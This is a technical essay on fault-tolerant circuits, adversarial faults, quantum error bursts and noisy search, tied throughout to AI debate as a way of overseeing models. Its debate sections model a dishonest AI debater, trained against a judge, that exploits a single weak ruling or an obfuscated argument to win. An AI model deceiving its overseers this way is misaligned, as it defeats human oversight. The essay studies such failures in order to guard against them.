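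Independence enters the recursion through the term 3p². Two particular inputs are both wrong with probability p × p only if an error on one doesn't change the probability of an error on the other. Pippenger and McCann give a more general proof, for majority gates with many inputs arranged in a tree, which states the assumption in one line. For a cell v that reads d(v) others, they write E_w for the event that one of those others, w, is in error. They observe that "the d(v) events E_w are independent", because in a tree the cells that v reads don't depend on each other or on anything in common. In the next line they treat the number of wrong inputs as if it came from tossing d(v) biased coins, and the rest of the proof is algebra.

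In von Neumann's bundles, the shuffle serves the same purpose as the tree. It makes the three wires arriving at a majority gate unlikely to share a recent ancestor. Shuffling helps only because the failures themselves are independent. It can't separate errors with the same cause, such as three rulings on a step by judges who share a misconception, or three subclaims that rest on one mistaken premise.

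Von Neumann called the premise "the simplified probability assumption" in his table of contents, and he returned to it towards the end of the lectures.

### How much noise, at what cost

Restoring a bit is easier than computing with it, so a complete construction tolerates less noise than the recursion suggests. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) lists the main results. Von Neumann's construction with three-input majority gates could restore a bit at any failure rate below 1/6, but could compute only at rates below about 0.0073. A version built entirely from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, could compute at rates below about 0.0107.

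A cautious calculation gives the figure of 0.0073. Let η be the highest error rate allowed on any wire. A computing gate with three inputs produces a wrong output with probability at most s = ε + 3η, even if the errors on its inputs depend on each other in the worst possible way. Now build three separate copies of the circuit up to that gate and feed their outputs to a majority gate. The error rate comes back down to η if

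ε + (1 − 2ε)(3s² − 2s³) ≤ η

Some value of η satisfies this only if ε is at most about 0.0073, and at that limit η is about 0.018. The argument therefore allows any dependence among the inputs of a computing gate, as long as the three copies fail independently. The construction takes a very large amount of hardware, because every layer triples all the layers before it. A circuit 100 layers deep would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ copies of its first layer.

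Bundles avoid this growth. If each of the n wires in a bundle is wrong independently at a rate safely below 1/2, the chance that most of them are wrong falls exponentially with n. A circuit of N gates has about N bundles that could fail, so for a total error probability of ε_L the designer needs n proportional to log(N/ε_L). Von Neumann argued for this overhead, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous. Suppose a circuit of a million gates is allowed to fail once in a million runs. Then N/ε_L is 10¹², and expanding the circuit to a billion gates raises it to 10¹⁵. The logarithm grows by only 25%, and so does the number of wires needed in each bundle.

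Later work found exact limits for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Formulas are trees, so separate branches never share a failure. Hajek and Weller showed that formulas with three-input gates can compute at any failure rate up to 1/6, the same as the threshold for restoring. For two-input gates, Evans and Pippenger found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. The limit also depends on which gates are used. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (Shutty, Wootters and Hayden, 2020) proved that formulas of noisy AND gates and perfect XOR gates work up to exactly 1/6. Tan and colleagues reached 1/6 with noisy two-input gates whose wires can carry a third value, which signals an error so that later gates can disregard that wire. All of these results assume that gates fail independently.

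### Random places, hostile values

Von Neumann mentioned that a weaker assumption than independence would be desirable. One such assumption is that independent events stochastically dominate the failures. This means that faults can be assigned to gates independently, with probability ε for each gate, so that only gates with faults fail. Pippenger and McCann's adversary, who sees the inputs and every fault, chooses which of those gates fail.

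The condition that any k chosen gates all fail with probability at most εᵏ still permits a good deal of dependence. The adversary can make two gates fail only together, or never together, but it can't make both fail with probability above ε². The condition holds if each gate's chance of failing is at most ε regardless of which earlier gates failed.

The nine judges with one shared blind spot violate the theorem's condition. They are all wrong together on 10% of questions, whereas independent faults at a rate of 10% would strike all nine only once in a billion questions. For the condition to hold, the fault rate r would have to satisfy r⁹ ≥ 0.1, which means a rate of at least 77%. No majority vote works at that rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this panel.

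Pippenger and McCann give another reason to assume an adversary. Random failures supply a circuit with random bits, which some algorithms can use to run faster. A theorem that assumes purely random failures could partly reflect this benefit. An adversary who can choose not to cause a failure removes the benefit.

Majority gates withstand the adversary because they are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose that the correct value is 0 everywhere. The adversary wants as many 1s as possible, and setting a faulty gate to 1 never turns a later 1 into a 0. Its best strategy is therefore the greedy one of forcing the wrong value at every fault. This single strategy maximises the chance of error at every place and time, so knowing the future gives the adversary no advantage. Majority gates treat 0 and 1 symmetrically, so the same analysis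 applies when the correct value is 1.

The greedy adversary never lets a failure cancel an error, which changes the recursion slightly:

p′ = ε + (1 − ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Setting p′ = p and dividing by 1 − p gives (1 − ε)(1 − p)(1 + 2p) = 1. The product (1 − p)(1 + 2p) is never more than 9/8, so once ε exceeds 1/9 the only steady state is p = 1, where error is certain. The adversary thus lowers the threshold from 1/6 to 1/9. It makes almost no difference at low fault rates. With ε = 0.01, the error rate settles at 1.03% with or without the adversary.

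Gates with more inputs can tolerate fault rates close to 1/2. Pippenger and McCann prove this for a cellular automaton, a network of cells that each hold one bit and update it at each step from the bits of their neighbours. They require the network only to remember a single bit, since other constructions can turn a reliable memory into a reliable computer. If the fault rate is 1/2 − ξ, a majority vote among roughly (2/ξ²) log(4/ξ) neighbours at each cell is enough.

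The proof is by induction on time, with the hypothesis that every cell is wrong with probability at most 1/2 − ξ/2. At the next step, a cell is wrong only if a fault strikes it, which has probability 1/2 − ξ, or if at least about half of its neighbours were wrong. With enough independent neighbours, the second event has probability at most ξ/2, so the total is again at most 1/2 − ξ/2.

At a fault rate of 40%, 741 neighbours per cell are enough for a tree to keep every cell right at least 55% of the time, indefinitely. Pippenger and McCann also prove a lower bound of 1/(4ξ²) neighbours, here 25, which holds even without an adversary. The proof limits how much information about the original bit can reach a cell. Each path of t noisy steps carries at most (2ξ)²ᵗ bits, and at most dᵗ such paths lead to a cell with d neighbours, so the information shrinks towards zero unless d × (2ξ)² is at least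 1.

### Faults that stay

All of this depends on how the cells are connected. Suppose each cell on a square grid takes a majority vote among itself and its four neighbours. If a 2 × 2 block of cells is wrong, each of its cells gets three wrong votes out of five, its own and those of two neighbours, so the vote never corrects the block. McCann and Pippenger (2012), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*, call such a block a self-sustaining island. Random faults keep creating these islands until the grid loses the bit it was storing. Trees and other rapidly branching networks can avoid this because any finite island has enough outside neighbours to outvote it.

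The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that works on the square grid. Each cell takes a majority vote among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The north-eastern corner of any finite island of wrong cells has two correct neighbours, so it recovers, and the cells next to it can then recover in the same way. A 2 × 2 block disappears in three steps. Toom proved that his rule remembers a bit forever if faults are rare enough, even when the adversary chooses the faulty cells' values. The rule can also protect a computation. Conway's Game of Life is a grid rule that can carry out any computation, and running it in two dimensions with Toom's rule in two more gives a reliable general-purpose computer.

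These faults are transient. A cell that has a fault works normally at the next step, and a fault now doesn't make another one more likely later. Toom's rule can't tolerate any positive rate of manufacturing faults, which are random but permanent.

A single row of cells is enough to show why. Suppose that one cell is permanently wrong. Its western neighbour usually stays correct, because it and its own northern neighbour outvote the bad cell. But sooner or later a transient fault makes that western neighbour wrong too. It then stays wrong, because its own vote and its eastern neighbour's make two wrong votes out of three. The same then happens to the next cell to the west. The row of errors can grow but never shrink, and on an infinite grid every cell has a permanently faulty one somewhere to its east. If both kinds of fault have a rate of one in a thousand, a typical cell is about 1,000 cells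 from the nearest permanent fault to its east, and the row takes about 1,000 steps to advance by one cell, so the bit is lost after roughly a million steps.

McCann and Pippenger report McCann's stronger result that no monotone two-state rule on the two-dimensional grid can tolerate both kinds of fault together. A three-dimensional version of Toom's rule can, but it may be impossible to build at scale, because the power and heat of a solid block of components grow with its volume and have to pass through its surface. The tree-like networks also tolerate both kinds, but McCann and Pippenger needed a new proof because Toom's theorem depends on the faults being transient.

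In debate, a permanent fault corresponds to a persistent error, such as a judge's misunderstanding of a term, which repeated questions can't correct. Permanent faults do less harm if they occur at random places and the network branches enough. A misunderstood term affects every step that uses it, so its errors follow a different pattern from either kind of fault in these theorems.

### When better gates do harm

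Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, a report in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, proved that a formula that works when all its gates fail at the same rate can stop working if some of them are better. The limit for two-input gates that all have the same failure rate is Evans and Pippenger's 8.856%. Unger showed that, for some rate α below this limit, formulas can compute any function reliably if every gate fails at exactly α, but almost no function has a reliable formula if an adversary may set each gate's failure rate to either α or zero. The adversary sets the rates in advance, without seeing any inputs or failures, and can change a gate only by making it perfect.

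A calculation with NOR gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 0, shows how perfect gates can destroy a signal. If each input of a perfect NOR gate is independently 0 with probability a, the output is 0 with probability 1 − a². The input and output probabilities are equal when a is about 0.618. For gates at the noise limit, they are equal when a is about 0.608.

Near that limit, a deep formula can carry only a faint signal. A wire might carry a 0 with probability just above 0.608 for one input and just below 0.608 for another. The formula can use this difference when its gates are noisy, because noise puts the balance point at 0.608, between the two probabilities. If the next block of gates is perfect, the balance point is 0.618, above both probabilities. Each layer then moves both to the other side of the balance point and about 24% further from it. After about twenty layers, both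 inputs produce almost the same sequence of near-certain 0s and 1s, so the output no longer depends on the input.

The result concerns a narrow range of high failure rates. Unger acknowledges that at low enough rates, fault tolerance is possible even against an adversary who adapts to the inputs and to earlier gates. He didn't determine α, and he proved the theorem only for formulas, though he believed it holds for circuits too. A manufacturer who can test gates and use only similar ones isn't affected, but chipmakers print their gates in place and can't easily sort them. The theorem shows that a design may depend on the actual error rates as well as on an upper limit for them. Majority gates used purely as memory don't have this problem, because their guarantee holds even against an adversary who may suppress any failure.

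### Error bursts in Google's processors

The assumption of random, independent faults is most likely to hold in hardware, because no one aims the faults there. Quantum processors test it severely because their parts fail so often. A repetition code stores one bit in a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and repeatedly compares neighbours to find errors. The code's distance d is the number of qubits that hold the data, and the code can correct errors on any minority of them. It protects against only one of the two basic kinds of quantum error, so it is no use for running algorithms, but it can show how far redundancy can reduce errors.

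If errors are rare and independent, each increase of two in a code's distance should divide the error rate by the same factor. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and its collaborators ran a code of distance 29 for 2 × 10¹⁰ correction cycles, or 5.5 hours of processor time. Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a constant factor of 8.4 at each step, as predicted. Above distance 15, the decline slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Had the trend continued, going from distance 15 to distance 29 would have cut the error rate by another factor of about three million.

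The cause was six large bursts of errors, roughly one an hour, each hitting a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits at once. Six bursts in 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles is a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to the floor, as one would expect if a burst defeats the code about half the time. The floor is an estimate based on few events. At the full distance of 29, the team saw no failures and attributed this to luck in decoding the worst bursts.

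Each burst decayed with a time constant of about 400 microseconds, so the six together took up less than a millionth of the running time. Tests of individual qubits would therefore hardly register them, much as testing judges one at a time doesn't reveal a shared blind spot. In the same paper, correlated errors caused by leakage did harm out of proportion to their number. Leakage occurs when a qubit enters a state outside the two that represent 0 and 1, and it can disturb neighbouring qubits. Removing leakage from a distance-5 code reduced the number of detected errors by only 12%, but the factor by which each step in distance cuts the logical error rate improved by 35%.

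*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports that an earlier Google processor had an error floor of about 10⁻⁶ with a repetition code of distance 25. High-energy radiation, which struck about once every ten seconds, caused this floor. The later 10,000-fold improvement came mainly from redesigned junctions that made the qubits less sensitive to the impacts, and more copies would not have achieved it.

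In 2024 the team didn't know what caused the remaining bursts. *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traced them to radiation as well. The researchers monitored 60 qubits continuously and found a burst every 71 seconds on average. The impacts lowered the frequencies of the affected qubits for about a millisecond, causing errors in many of them at once. Most bursts were small, but about every 22 minutes one affected more than half the qubits. When the researchers ran a repetition code on one part of the chip and monitored an adjacent part, bursts appeared in both at the same time.

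Kurilovich and colleagues call this a plausible explanation of the floor. They also changed the code's circuit to cancel slow frequency shifts, which shortened the bursts from about a millisecond to about ten microseconds. They warn that this change may not carry over to other codes. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) still gives 10⁻¹⁰ as the floor for the distance-29 experiment.

Whether larger codes can overcome such bursts depends on how strong the bursts are and how long they last. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) finds that rare bursts make a repetition code fail more often but leave it with a threshold, so adding qubits still helps. The toric code, a two-dimensional code that protects against both kinds of quantum error, can lose its threshold if the error rate during bursts is too high, however low the rate is the rest of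 the time. *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) finds that the surface code, a close relative of the toric code, tolerates bursts with little extra overhead if they are brief, they are much further apart than the time one logical operation takes, and the error rate during a burst stays below a separate threshold.

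## Circuits whose faults an adversary places

Unlike radiation, an adversary would aim at the weakest part of a chip. An adversary who can corrupt even one gate arbitrarily can defeat any circuit by flipping its output gate, as Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues (2022) show in *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*. Extra copies of the circuit don't help, because some last gate has to combine their outputs. Von Neumann's circuits have the same weak point, but when faults are random, that gate fails only with probability ε.

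Carrying the answer on a bundle of wires removes that target, but an adversary can still concentrate its faults on one bundle, just as five wrong votes on a single step overturned the thousand-step argument. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (Anshu, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) points out that every scheme that simply repeats each bit has this weakness. A positive result therefore has to restrict the adversary or require less of the circuit.

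### A small fraction of every level

Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* describes a model that she and Mario Szegedy published in 1995. The gates are arranged in levels, each level reads only the one before it, and the adversary may corrupt a small constant fraction of the gates on every level. If the fraction is 1%, the adversary can't corrupt any gate on a level with fewer than 100 gates. The last few levels are then perfectly reliable, so the model avoids the output-gate problem. Gál compares this to building those levels from more expensive hardware.

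The adversary may also corrupt a small fraction of the inputs, so the circuit can't always tell an input from its near neighbours. Gál and Szegedy therefore ask only for a loosened version of the function. A circuit computes a function f of n bits δ-loosely if it meets two conditions:

- It outputs 1 on every input x with f(x) = 1.
- It outputs 0 on x if f is 0 at x and at every input that differs from x in at most δn bits.

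On all other inputs, the circuit may output anything. Suppose f asks whether at least 600 of 1,000 reviewers approve a paper, and δ is 5%, or 50 reviewers. The circuit must output 1 if 600 or more approve and 0 if 549 or fewer do. If 550 to 599 approve, it may output either.

Loosening does little harm in that case, but for other questions it can make the circuit's answer useless. If f tests whether all 1,000 steps of an argument are true, a loose circuit must accept a perfect argument but may also accept one with up to 50 false steps, so an obfuscated argument with a single flaw could pass. If f tests whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, a circuit that always outputs 1 qualifies, because every input is at most one change away from an input with an odd number of 1s.

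Gál and Szegedy's main construction handles symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1. For any looseness δ, the circuit tolerates some constant fraction of faulty gates at each level, using O(n) gates and O(log n) levels. Both counts are within a constant factor of what the function needs without faults.

The construction uses comparators, each made of an AND gate and an OR gate that read the same two bits. The AND gate outputs the smaller bit and the OR gate outputs the larger. A comparator only reorders its inputs, so one wrong input produces exactly one wrong output. The number of wrong bits after a level is therefore at most the number before it plus the number of faulty gates on that level. In an ordinary circuit, a wrong bit that feeds two gates can become two wrong bits, which can become four at the next level.

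A few levels of comparators can form a halver, which moves most of the 0s into one half of the wires and most of the 1s into the other. The circuit applies halvers repeatedly, keeping one half each time, to narrow the wires to a thin slice of the sorted order. For the 1,000 reviewers, with 0s sorted first, the slice lies between positions 401 and 450. If at least 600 approve, those positions all hold 1s in a perfect sort, and if at most 549 approve, they all hold 0s. Faults and misplaced bits spoil only a small part of the slice. More halvers then shrink it while preserving its overwhelming majority, until so few wires remain that the adversary can't corrupt any of the gates. An ordinary majority vote on those wires then gives the output.

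### Proofs that a checker can test in a few places

A single false line can invalidate a long proof, and a reader who samples a few lines will probably miss it. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover rewrites the proof so that a reader can check it by sampling. A true claim has some proof that always passes the test, while any attempted proof of a false claim fails with at least some fixed probability. By the PCP theorem, a checker needs to read only a constant number of bits of such a proof, and Harsha (2004) notes that three are enough.

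Gál and Szegedy found that fault-tolerant circuits yield proofs of this kind. Suppose a prover claims that some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, and the prover and checker both have a fault-tolerant circuit for testing assignments. The prover writes down the value of every gate in a run that outputs 1. The checker draws one random number, uses it to pick a gate on each level, and reads that gate's value and its two inputs. It accepts if each chosen gate's value follows from its inputs and the circuit's final output is 1.

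If the claim is false and the prover falsifies less than the tolerable fraction of gates on every level, the list describes a run with errors the circuit is designed to tolerate, so the output is 0 and the checker rejects. To avoid this, the prover must falsify at least that fraction on some level. If the fraction is 1%, a single round catches this with probability at least 0.5%, and 920 rounds catch it 99% of the time. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the circuit, although each round reads three bits per level and larger circuits have more levels.

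In the circuit debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, Alice also writes down a value for every gate, but the judge needs Bob to find the false one. Here the checker can find false values without Bob by checking gates at random. One false gate can't change the output of a fault-tolerant circuit, so a liar has to give false values for many gates on the same level.

Gál and Szegedy's circuits for general functions already depend on the PCP theorem, so the link didn't give a new proof of it. The circuits also depend on an input code designed for the particular function f. For inputs where f is 1, the codeword includes a proof of that fact, so whoever encodes the input has already worked out the answer. Gál listed finding a code that doesn't depend on the function as an open problem.

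She also proved that an efficient general method for making circuits fault-tolerant on plain inputs would imply P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Some encoding is therefore probably unavoidable. Take a logical formula with n variables and add enough dummy inputs that the adversary may alter all n variables without exceeding its limit. If some assignment makes the formula true, the fault-tolerant circuit must output 1 even after the adversary overwrites that assignment with a fixed string, such as all 1s. If no assignment does, the circuit must output 0. Running the circuit once on that string would therefore settle whether the formula can be true.

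Anshu and colleagues solved both open problems 31 years later. They convert any circuit into one that works even if an adversary corrupts N^(1−o(1)) of its N wires, chosen freely at every time step. For large enough N, that is more than N^0.99, or N raised to any other fixed power below 1. The best earlier scheme they cite, by Spielman, tolerated at most about N^(1/4), or roughly 1,000 wires out of 10¹². The new code doesn't depend on the function being computed, and the construction doesn't use the PCP theorem. It yields a somewhat weaker version of that theorem, in which the number of bits the checker reads grows as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length.

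Their method encodes all the bits together, so that no small set of wires holds any one of them. In a Reed–Solomon code, the wires carry the values of a polynomial at many points. With 100 points, two different polynomials of degree below 10 agree at nine points at most, so their codewords differ in at least 91 places. The circuit can add or multiply encoded numbers point by point, which keeps a fault at one point from spreading to others. But each multiplication can double the degree, and after four in a row it can exceed the number of points, so the code no longer protects anything. Anshu and colleagues arrange the values in a many-dimensional grid in which every line is a codeword. They reduce the degree along one direction at a time and correct errors between these steps.

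The output-gate problem remains. The circuit's answer is a codeword, and somebody reliable has to encode the input beforehand and decode the answer afterwards. Anshu and colleagues note that fault tolerance is impossible in their model if the input isn't encoded.

### Gates that can only repeat an input

Kleitman, Leighton and Ma restricted what a faulty gate can do. In *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018) retell Kleitman et al.'s question as a puzzle. Somebody has mixed a few AND gates into the box of OR gates and a few OR gates into the box of AND gates, and all the gates look the same. The puzzle is whether you can still build a circuit that works.

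Confusing the two kinds of gate is an example of a short-circuit error, in which a faulty gate outputs the value of one of its inputs and the adversary chooses which. If both inputs have the same value, the gate still outputs that value, so an adversary who corrupts the output gate achieves nothing when both inputs to that gate carry the right answer. Von Neumann's faulty gates can be wrong even when their inputs agree, but their locations are random, so neither model is strictly harsher than the other.

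Kleitman, Leighton and Ma showed how to make a circuit of s gates survive any e short circuits by building about e copies and combining them with a majority circuit that also withstands short circuits. The resulting circuit has on the order of e·s + e^1.58 gates. They also proved that even the AND function needs at least on the order of e log e / log log e gates to survive e faults. Because this bound grows faster than e, no circuit for AND can survive a constant fraction of faults if the adversary can place them anywhere.

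Kalai, Lewko and Rao's *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (2012) instead limits the number of faults on each path from an input to the output. Some such limit is necessary because an adversary who controls a whole path can connect the output directly to the input at its end. One of the paper's examples shows how much this limit still allows. It computes x AND y with a tree of AND gates five levels deep. Each of the tree's 32 leaves has an address of five letters, L or R, giving the path to it from the output. The leaves whose addresses have at least three Ls are labeled x, and the others are labeled y.

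This tree gives the correct output even with two short circuits on every path. Suppose x is 0 and y is 1. Consider the path that starts at the output and goes left at every gate, except that at a short-circuited gate it follows whichever input the adversary has connected. The adversary diverts the path at most twice, so it goes left at least three times and ends at a copy of x, which is 0. Going back up the path, each working AND gate has a 0 among its inputs and each short-circuited gate repeats the 0 below it, so the output is 0. If y is 0 and x is 1, the same argument works going right. The adversary could short-circuit all the gates on the bottom two levels, 24 of the tree's 31, without changing the answer.

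### The Karchmer–Wigderson game

Formulas that mix AND and OR gates need a more general method, which Kalai and colleagues took from a game invented by Karchmer and Wigderson. Two players, whom Kalai and colleagues call Alice and Omar, know a function f. One holds an input x with f(x) = 0 and the other holds an input y with f(y) = 1. The inputs must differ because the outputs do, and the players have to agree on a position where x and y differ.

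They can use a formula for f to play. They start at its output and walk down to a leaf, with Alice choosing the way at AND gates and Omar at OR gates. Every gate they visit is 0 on Alice's input x and 1 on Omar's input y. This is true of the output by assumption. At an AND gate, at least one input is 0 on x, and Alice moves to one that is. That input is 1 on y, because an AND gate is 1 only when all its inputs are. At an OR gate, Omar moves to an input that is 1 on y, and it must be 0 on x. The leaf they reach is a variable, or the negation of one, on which x and y differ.

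For example, the majority of three bits a, b and c is 1 when

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

is 1. Suppose Alice holds 010 and Omar holds 101. At the top OR gate, Omar chooses the right-hand part, which is 1 on his input. At its AND gate, Alice chooses c, which is 0 on hers. They have found a position where they differ in two moves.

Karchmer and Wigderson proved the converse, that any conversation that always wins the game gives a formula for f. The formula has an AND gate wherever Alice speaks, an OR gate wherever Omar speaks, and a variable or its negation wherever the conversation ends. The smallest depth of a formula for f therefore equals the smallest number of bits the players need to exchange.

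### From reliable conversations to reliable formulas

In the game, a short-circuited gate lets the adversary choose the next move instead of the player. Both players see where the walk goes, so the player who should have moved knows that something went wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that if the players can still win despite such interference, the formula built from their conversation survives the corresponding short circuits. It is therefore enough to repair the conversation, which is easier than repairing the computation directly.

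Their conversation adds a third move, which takes the walk back up two levels. A player uses it whenever the walk has reached a place that is inconsistent with that player's input. Progress is the depth at which the walk last agreed with the correct path, minus the number of undisturbed moves needed to return there. Every undisturbed move raises progress by at least one, and every interference lowers it by at most two. Each interference therefore requires at most three extra moves, one to replace the wasted move and two to recover the lost progress. If the original conversation has 2d moves and the adversary interferes 2e times, 2d + 6e moves are enough.

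Since players now have three options, the formula uses gates with three inputs. It tolerates e faulty AND gates and e faulty OR gates on a path of 2d + 6e gates, where d is the depth of the original formula. The fraction e/(2d + 6e) can be made arbitrarily close to 1/6, compared with a limit of 1/10 for two-input gates. The formula's size grows polynomially, but the polynomial can be enormous. For an original formula of depth 20, which has up to about a million leaves, choosing e = 20 gives a depth of 160 and a tolerance of 12.5%. A full tree of three-input gates at that depth has about 10⁷⁶ leaves.

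Braverman and colleagues raised the limit from 1/6 to 1/5 by using the fact that short circuits are one-sided. A faulty AND gate can only turn a 0 into a 1, and a faulty OR gate can only turn a 1 into a 0, so faulty OR gates do no harm when the right output is 0. They therefore counted the interference with each player separately and designed a conversation that tolerates interference with almost a fifth of all moves on each side. They also proved that 1/5 is the most any formula can tolerate without growing exponentially. At that level, the adversary can make the conversation look the same to one player in two situations that require different answers.

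Formulas are trees, but in a general circuit several gates can read the same output. Efremenko and colleagues handled this case with a tolerance of 1/51. Many paths can lead to the same gate, so a player who sees only the current position doesn't know where to go back to. Remembering the whole path would make the circuit exponentially large, so their players remember only a few earlier positions, roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on levels back. This is enough to undo any number of errors with a proportional amount of work. Efremenko and colleagues conjecture that some circuits require the resulting growth in size.

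| Result | Short circuits it survives | Size, starting from s gates |
|---|---|---|
| Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, any circuit | any e gates | on the order of e·s + e^1.58 |
| Kalai and colleagues, formulas | just under 1/10 of each path, or 1/6 with three-input gates | polynomial in s |
| Braverman and colleagues, formulas | just under 1/5 of each path | polynomial in s |
| Efremenko and colleagues, any circuit | 1/51 of each path | s^O(log s) |

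In the last three results, the adversary knows the entire design and the input before choosing the faults. The guarantee comes only from the limits on where faults can occur and what they can do.

### Which limits a debate could supply

An adversary who knows everything is a reasonable model of a debater that has trained against a judge for a long time. Finding anything in a debate that limits such an adversary is harder. When a recursive debate follows one path, the judge's ruling at the end decides the winner, so that ruling is as vulnerable as a circuit's output gate. A debater that can choose any one ruling and get the result it wants there will win, even if the judge is reliable everywhere else.

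A judge would satisfy the short-circuit condition if it never rejected a conclusion whose subclaims were all true and never accepted one whose subclaims were all false. Researchers could test this by showing people steps whose subclaims are all true or all false. A judge who meets the condition can still make serious mistakes. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater supports F with A and A ⇒ F, one of which is false. A judge who accepts F because the other is true has treated an AND as an OR, which is a short circuit. The theorems would then require such mistakes to make up less than a fixed fraction of the steps on every path, including the paths that a dishonest debater designs to cause them.

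The Karchmer–Wigderson walk resembles the path through an argument tree. Both start at the top and depend on a property that good play preserves at every step. In the game, the current gate is 0 on one player's input and 1 on the other's. In a debate about a false claim that rests on several subclaims, the current claim is false, and an honest opponent keeps it so by moving to a false subclaim, much as Alice moves to a gate input that is 0. This is only an analogy, since the theorems are about formulas and don't show that a debate can tolerate the same fraction of bad moves.

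The main difference is that Alice can evaluate every gate on her own input, so she always knows a correct move and notices when the walk has gone wrong, while an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to guess. After one wrong guess, every claim the debater reaches is true. Letting her go back wouldn't help much, because she would discover the mistake only on reaching a claim simple enough to check, and would have to search the tree leaf by leaf. Alice and Omar also want the same outcome and will both retrace their steps, whereas a dishonest debater gains from keeping the debate on the wrong branch.

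Gál and Szegedy's proof-checking method is better suited to cases where nobody knows where the false steps are, because a random check still works. The method depends on the circuit being fixed in advance, so that the prover only fills in the values. Debate could use the same approach by making both sides argue within a fixed, redundant structure in which one false step can't decide the outcome. Anshu and colleagues' construction provides such a structure for questions that are purely computational. When the answer depends on human judgements, those judgements are unencoded inputs. If changing one of them would change the right answer, no circuit can correct for a judge getting it wrong.

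## Search and communication when the answers may be lies

A fault-tolerant circuit is built with redundancy, but a checker who receives an ordinary argument has to look for the flaw by asking questions. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation in about a million lines, each giving the result so far, and every line after her first mistake is wrong. The checker asks whether the middle line is right. If it is, the first mistake comes later, and if it isn't, the first mistake is there or earlier. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions find the first wrong line. But a single wrong answer sends the search to the wrong place. The number of extra questions needed to make the search reliable depends on what determines which answers are wrong.

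### Random errors

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) assumes that each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above 1/2, and that errors are independent even when the checker repeats a question. The simplest remedy is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. A search that takes d questions without errors then takes on the order of d log(d/Q) questions, where Q is the probability of failure that the checker will accept. For example, if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a 20-question search that asks each question eleven times takes 220 questions and fails at most 0.6% of the time.

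The checker can do much better by backtracking when an earlier answer looks wrong. In Feige and colleagues' search, the checker begins each stage by asking whether the target lies in the current range. If the answers indicate that it doesn't, the checker assumes that an earlier answer was wrong and returns to the previous, wider range, much as Kalai and colleagues' players move back up a formula. As long as each move goes the right way with probability at least 2/3, a search among N lines needs a number of moves proportional to log(N/Q). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee also holds if an adversary makes some answers more reliable than others, a change that made some of Unger's formulas fail.

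Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the constant. For an error rate p and a failure probability δ, the average number of questions when N is large is about

(1 − δ) log₂ N / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in one answer, 0.53 when the error rate p is 10%. The first term is the number of questions needed to locate the flaw. The second is the number needed to confirm that the line before it is right and the line itself is wrong. For a million lines, 10% errors and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 43 questions, though it leaves out terms that may matter at this size. An algorithm that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974 needs at most 56 on average.

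At an error rate of 40%, an answer carries 0.03 bits of information, and the formula gives about 800 questions. At 50%, an answer carries no information. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position.

Feige and colleagues showed that when a checker must confirm every step of an argument, the average number of questions per step needn't grow with the argument's length, because the checker can save most of the repetition for steps that look false. Suppose the checker asks about each of 1,000 steps until "true" answers lead by three or "false" answers lead by six. If 10% of answers are wrong, a false step passes with probability (1/9)³, or 0.14%. A true step fails with probability (1/9)⁶, so the chance of rejecting a sound argument is about 0.19%. A true step takes 3.75 questions on average, and the whole argument takes about 3,750. Taking 21 votes on every step has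 a similar risk of rejecting a sound argument but takes 21,000 questions. In a longer argument, the checker needs a bigger lead of "false" answers before it rejects a step, but few true steps come near that lead, so the average hardly changes.

Other problems about the same steps don't allow this reduction in questions. To decide whether the number of true steps is even, the checker needs on the order of N log(N/Q) questions, because a mistake about any one step changes the result.

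### When asking again changes nothing

These methods all rely on errors being independent each time a question is repeated. Suppose the judge answers 10% of questions wrongly and always gives the same answer to the same question. The 20-question search then succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, however often the checker repeats each question. A checker who assumed independent errors would also become overconfident, because three identical answers would seem to raise the odds that they are right from 9:1 to 729:1, when the odds are still 9:1.

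Gu and Xu mention a version of the sorting problem in which an algorithm may compare each pair of items only once, so it can't average away a wrong comparison. Exact sorting is then impossible at any positive error rate. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the true order ranks higher, because every other item is above both or below both. With 1,000 items and a 10% error rate, about 100 of the 999 neighbouring pairs get a wrong result that no other comparison can correct. But at error rates below 1/16, a known algorithm can still sort approximately, putting each of n items within roughly log n places of its correct position.

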